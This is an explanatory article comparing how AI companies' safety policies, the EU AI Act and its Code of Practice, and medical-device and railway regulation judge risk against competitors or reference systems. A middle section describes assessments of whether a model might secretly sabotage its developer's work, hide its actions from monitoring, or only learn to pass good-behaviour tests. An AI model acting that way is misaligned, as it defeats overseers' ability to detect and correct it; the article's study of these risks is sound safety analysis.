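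They also worry about a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for all the others. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and to announce any reduction publicly. If every company followed that rule with accurate information, none could start a race, because a company may lower its safeguards only when another's are already weaker. But if one company ignores the rule, the others may lower their safeguards too, and mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose two companies start with equal safeguards, each underestimates the other's by 10%, and they take turns lowering their own to just above what they think the other has. After ten cuts in total, the safeguards are at about 35% of their original strength, although each company believes it has always been the more careful one.

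### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

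The earlier policy committed Anthropic, with one exception, to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all developers. If one company stops to improve its safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

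The argument depends on how the risk changes when only one company stops. Suppose there are two companies, one more careful than the other, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both stop to improve safety and 10% if neither does. If the chance is 12% when only the careful company stops, that company should continue unless the other also stops. If the chance is instead 6%, because there is one fewer dangerous model and the other company is under less pressure to hurry, the careful company should stop whatever the other does. Anthropic explains in the policy why stopping alone could raise the risk, but does not estimate by how much.

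Anthropic still makes some commitments that don't depend on competitors. For example, it will maintain or improve its protections against people who want help making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

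If Anthropic finds that the risk from the industry as a whole is high and continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report. If marginal risk played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve it. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must not continue.

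Appendix A of the policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model here means one that can automate AI research to the extent described below.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
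| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race with a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to.

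Missing information also has opposite effects under the two companies' rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to confirm rigorously that a competitor had weaker safeguards before lowering its own, so if it couldn't find out, its safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic's Appendix A requires a delay only when the company has clear or strong evidence about competitors, and without that evidence it may continue. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its judgement.

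The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively as one of the leading companies, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as strong biological safeguards. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices without a binding rule, but they don't show what it would do if stopping meant losing its place among the leaders, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover.

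GovAI, the research centre where Williams and colleagues work, gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also values the new reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But it fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reporting.

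### Thresholds tied to 2023 and to progress without AI

Some of Anthropic's danger thresholds are also relative, but their baselines don't change when a competitor releases a model. For example, a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

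The fixed year matters because capabilities often grow in small steps. Suppose each new model can do another tenth of the specialist's work. A team using the tenth model no longer needs the specialist, even though no model improved on its predecessor by more than a tenth. Comparing the tenth model with the models of 2023 shows the whole change.

The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. In February 2026 it described this acceleration as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happening in one year. Readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of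 researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling productivity may increase that rate by much less, because research also needs computing power.

Anthropic revised the definition again in July to account for the possibility that AI prevents a slowdown without speeding up progress. The rate of progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed before AI provided such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

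Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into a single year, for an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9 = 81$).

| Fastest gain before AI helped | Gain expected now without AI | Actual gain | Double both rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9 times | 81 times | Yes |
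| 9 times | 3 times | 9 times | No, it only matches the old record |
| 9 times | 27 times | 81 times | No, most of the gain would have happened anyway |

In the second case, AI has made progress twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because other factors might slow progress enough to keep it at the old rate. This is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but as a result the threshold doesn't measure how much the company depends on AI.

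METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, which is about the required rate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the doubling as a simple fact, but the policy also requires judging what caused it and what would have happened without AI's help. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

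A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a decision about a particular model is pending.

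### How hard it is to judge absolute risk

Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk is useful only if someone can estimate that risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, but METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August Anthropic itself was less sure. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities.

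Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work because it has dangerous aims of its own. The assessment rests on several claims, including that Anthropic's models probably can't do much in secret, that harmful tendencies affecting most of their behaviour would probably have come to light, and that monitoring would probably stop most of the remaining harm. Mowshowitz notes that these claims together imply a very low risk, but that Anthropic rated it as low, one step higher, because of its uncertainty.

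Anthropic also acknowledges that several of the claims would fail if its models were better at acting in secret than it thinks. This shared weakness matters a lot for the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three work only because the model can't hide what it is doing, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the total is about 5.1%, and almost all of it comes from the assumption that is hardest to test.

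In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

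Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a risk that is low only because capabilities are limited may not stay low for many more releases. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

Reviewers with more access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check how METR chose between them.

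Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks measurement is a more basic problem than access. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on tests of good behaviour has only learned to pass them. In her view, people are discussing how to audit companies' claims before anyone has worked out what would make such a claim checkable.

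### Comparing systems without knowing the right answer

If nobody can establish a system's absolute risk, comparing it with another system may be the best option. Jieshan Chen and colleagues argued for this in *MARIA* (2025), a framework for deciding whether an AI system should replace an existing process. Evaluators usually compare both with the correct answers, but those may be expensive to obtain, arrive years later or never become known. Many existing processes also have no record of errors, because people assumed they were safe. MARIA therefore compares how predictable and capable the two systems are and how they fare in interaction, and estimates the difference in risk without first calculating the risk of each.

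Suppose a university wants AI to mark students' essays. No essay has a true mark, but the university can have two examiners mark each essay and have the AI mark it twice. If the examiners' marks differ by 8 points on average and the AI's by 2, the AI is more predictable, and students will depend less on luck for their marks.

Consistency doesn't show that the AI's marks are better, since a program that gave every essay 60 points would be perfectly consistent. If the university instead judges the AI by how closely it agrees with the examiners, the AI will do well by copying any unfairness in their marking. Several comparisons can reveal more of these problems than one, but they can't reveal an error that both systems share.

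The method also needs an existing process whose risk people accept. Many uses of AI, such as marking essays or approving loans, have one. There is no such process for a model that could do the work of a whole research company, so comparing it with another new model means comparing two unknown risks.

### The most advanced models in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines a relative definition with a fixed threshold. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also presumes that a model has them if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change that threshold.

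A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, but ten thousand such chips could reach it in twelve days. A company can therefore tell before training starts whether it will reach the threshold. It couldn't do this with the relative definition, because nobody knows what a model can do before it exists, or how advanced other models will be by then.

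The two tests also fail in different ways. Under the relative definition, a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer qualify in 2027, even though it is just as dangerous. The fixed number still covers that model, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after three years a developer could use $10^{25}$ operations to train a model that would once have needed 27 times as many. A new model could then escape both tests, by staying below the fixed number and behind the most advanced models, yet be more dangerous than any model the law covered when it was passed.

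The Code of Practice adds another comparison. Under its Appendix 2, a company can skip parts of the full assessment of a risk, such as testing by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has gone through the full assessment, the risk was found acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
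- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models and for others that it can fully examine, including their parameters.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The early date let companies use the comparison from the start, before any model had gone through the Code's assessment. Years of use without a disaster are some evidence that a model is safe, but weak evidence about disasters that are expected to be rare. Companies must also know the other model well, which rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model, but not with one that anyone can download. Williams and colleagues write that the Code appears to let companies judge security measures against such open models, but that it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

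A new model counts as similarly safe or safer only if it creates no materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would foreseeably increase the risk. The company must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

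The benchmark rule requires the new model to be no more capable than the reference model on any benchmark. Most new flagship models would fail it, so the exemption suits smaller models and minor updates. But the rule works only if the benchmarks can still measure differences between models. If both models score 99%, the new one may still be far more capable. Anthropic had this problem with its own tests in August.

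### How small increases add up

The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for one model, but a small allowance can become large if each new model is compared with the one before. If every release may be 5% riskier than the last, the risk after $n$ releases is

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.05^n.$$

| Releases | Each compared with the one before | Each compared with the original |
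|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times the original risk | At most 1.05 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times | At most 1.05 times |
| 10 | 1.63 times | At most 1.05 times |
| 20 | 2.65 times | At most 1.05 times |

The increases are also hard to notice one at a time. Suppose the original model fails in 1% of trials and the next one in 1.05%. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical standard, needs about 640,000 trials of each model. Detecting the difference between the original and the twentieth release takes only about 1,000 trials of each. A company that keeps its original model for comparison can therefore detect, with far fewer trials, an increase it would probably miss by testing each release only against the previous one.

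The Code seems to block most such chains. A model released since July 2025 can be a reference only after the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of that assessment. Companies must therefore compare later models with the original reference or another fully assessed model. Risk could still drift upward through the full assessments, because companies set their own levels of acceptable risk and could accept slightly more each time.

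### Medical devices and trains

American regulators have judged new medical devices against older ones for decades. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. That older device may have been cleared the same way, and so may the one before it. The chain can end with a device that was on sale before May 1976, when the law began to require approval, and that regulators may never have checked for safety.

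In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a metal hip joint made by DePuy based on its similarity to earlier devices. DePuy recalled it two years later because too many patients needed another operation. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the joint's ancestry to 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including old metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. Manufacturers claimed only that each new device was similar to earlier ones, and nobody had to show in a clinical trial that the final combination worked.

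The wider evidence is less clear. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 recalls of devices that could cause serious harm or death. Regulators had cleared 80 of these devices through 510(k) and 21 through the stricter procedure that requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. But far more devices go through 510(k), so these numbers don't show that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous.

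Research on the chains themselves provides stronger evidence. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predecessors had been subject to the most serious kind of recall were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This may be partly because certain kinds of device, such as heart pumps, are dangerous however the manufacturer gets permission to sell them. Even so, a recalled predecessor is a clear warning, and a procedure based only on similarity can allow a new device with the same danger. The Code's rule about reference models that lose their status addresses this problem, at least on paper.

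Williams and colleagues describe a principle used by European transport regulators and known by its French initials, GAMAB, which means "globally at least as good". Under this principle, a new railway system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the system as a whole, so better brakes can make up for slightly worse doors.

If every new system has to be at least as safe as the best existing one, risk can't increase from one system to the next, and each safety improvement becomes the minimum for later systems. The companies' provisions on competitors could have the opposite effect because they let a company use a less careful competitor as the reference. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguards is closer to the railway principle, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model until it has matched them.
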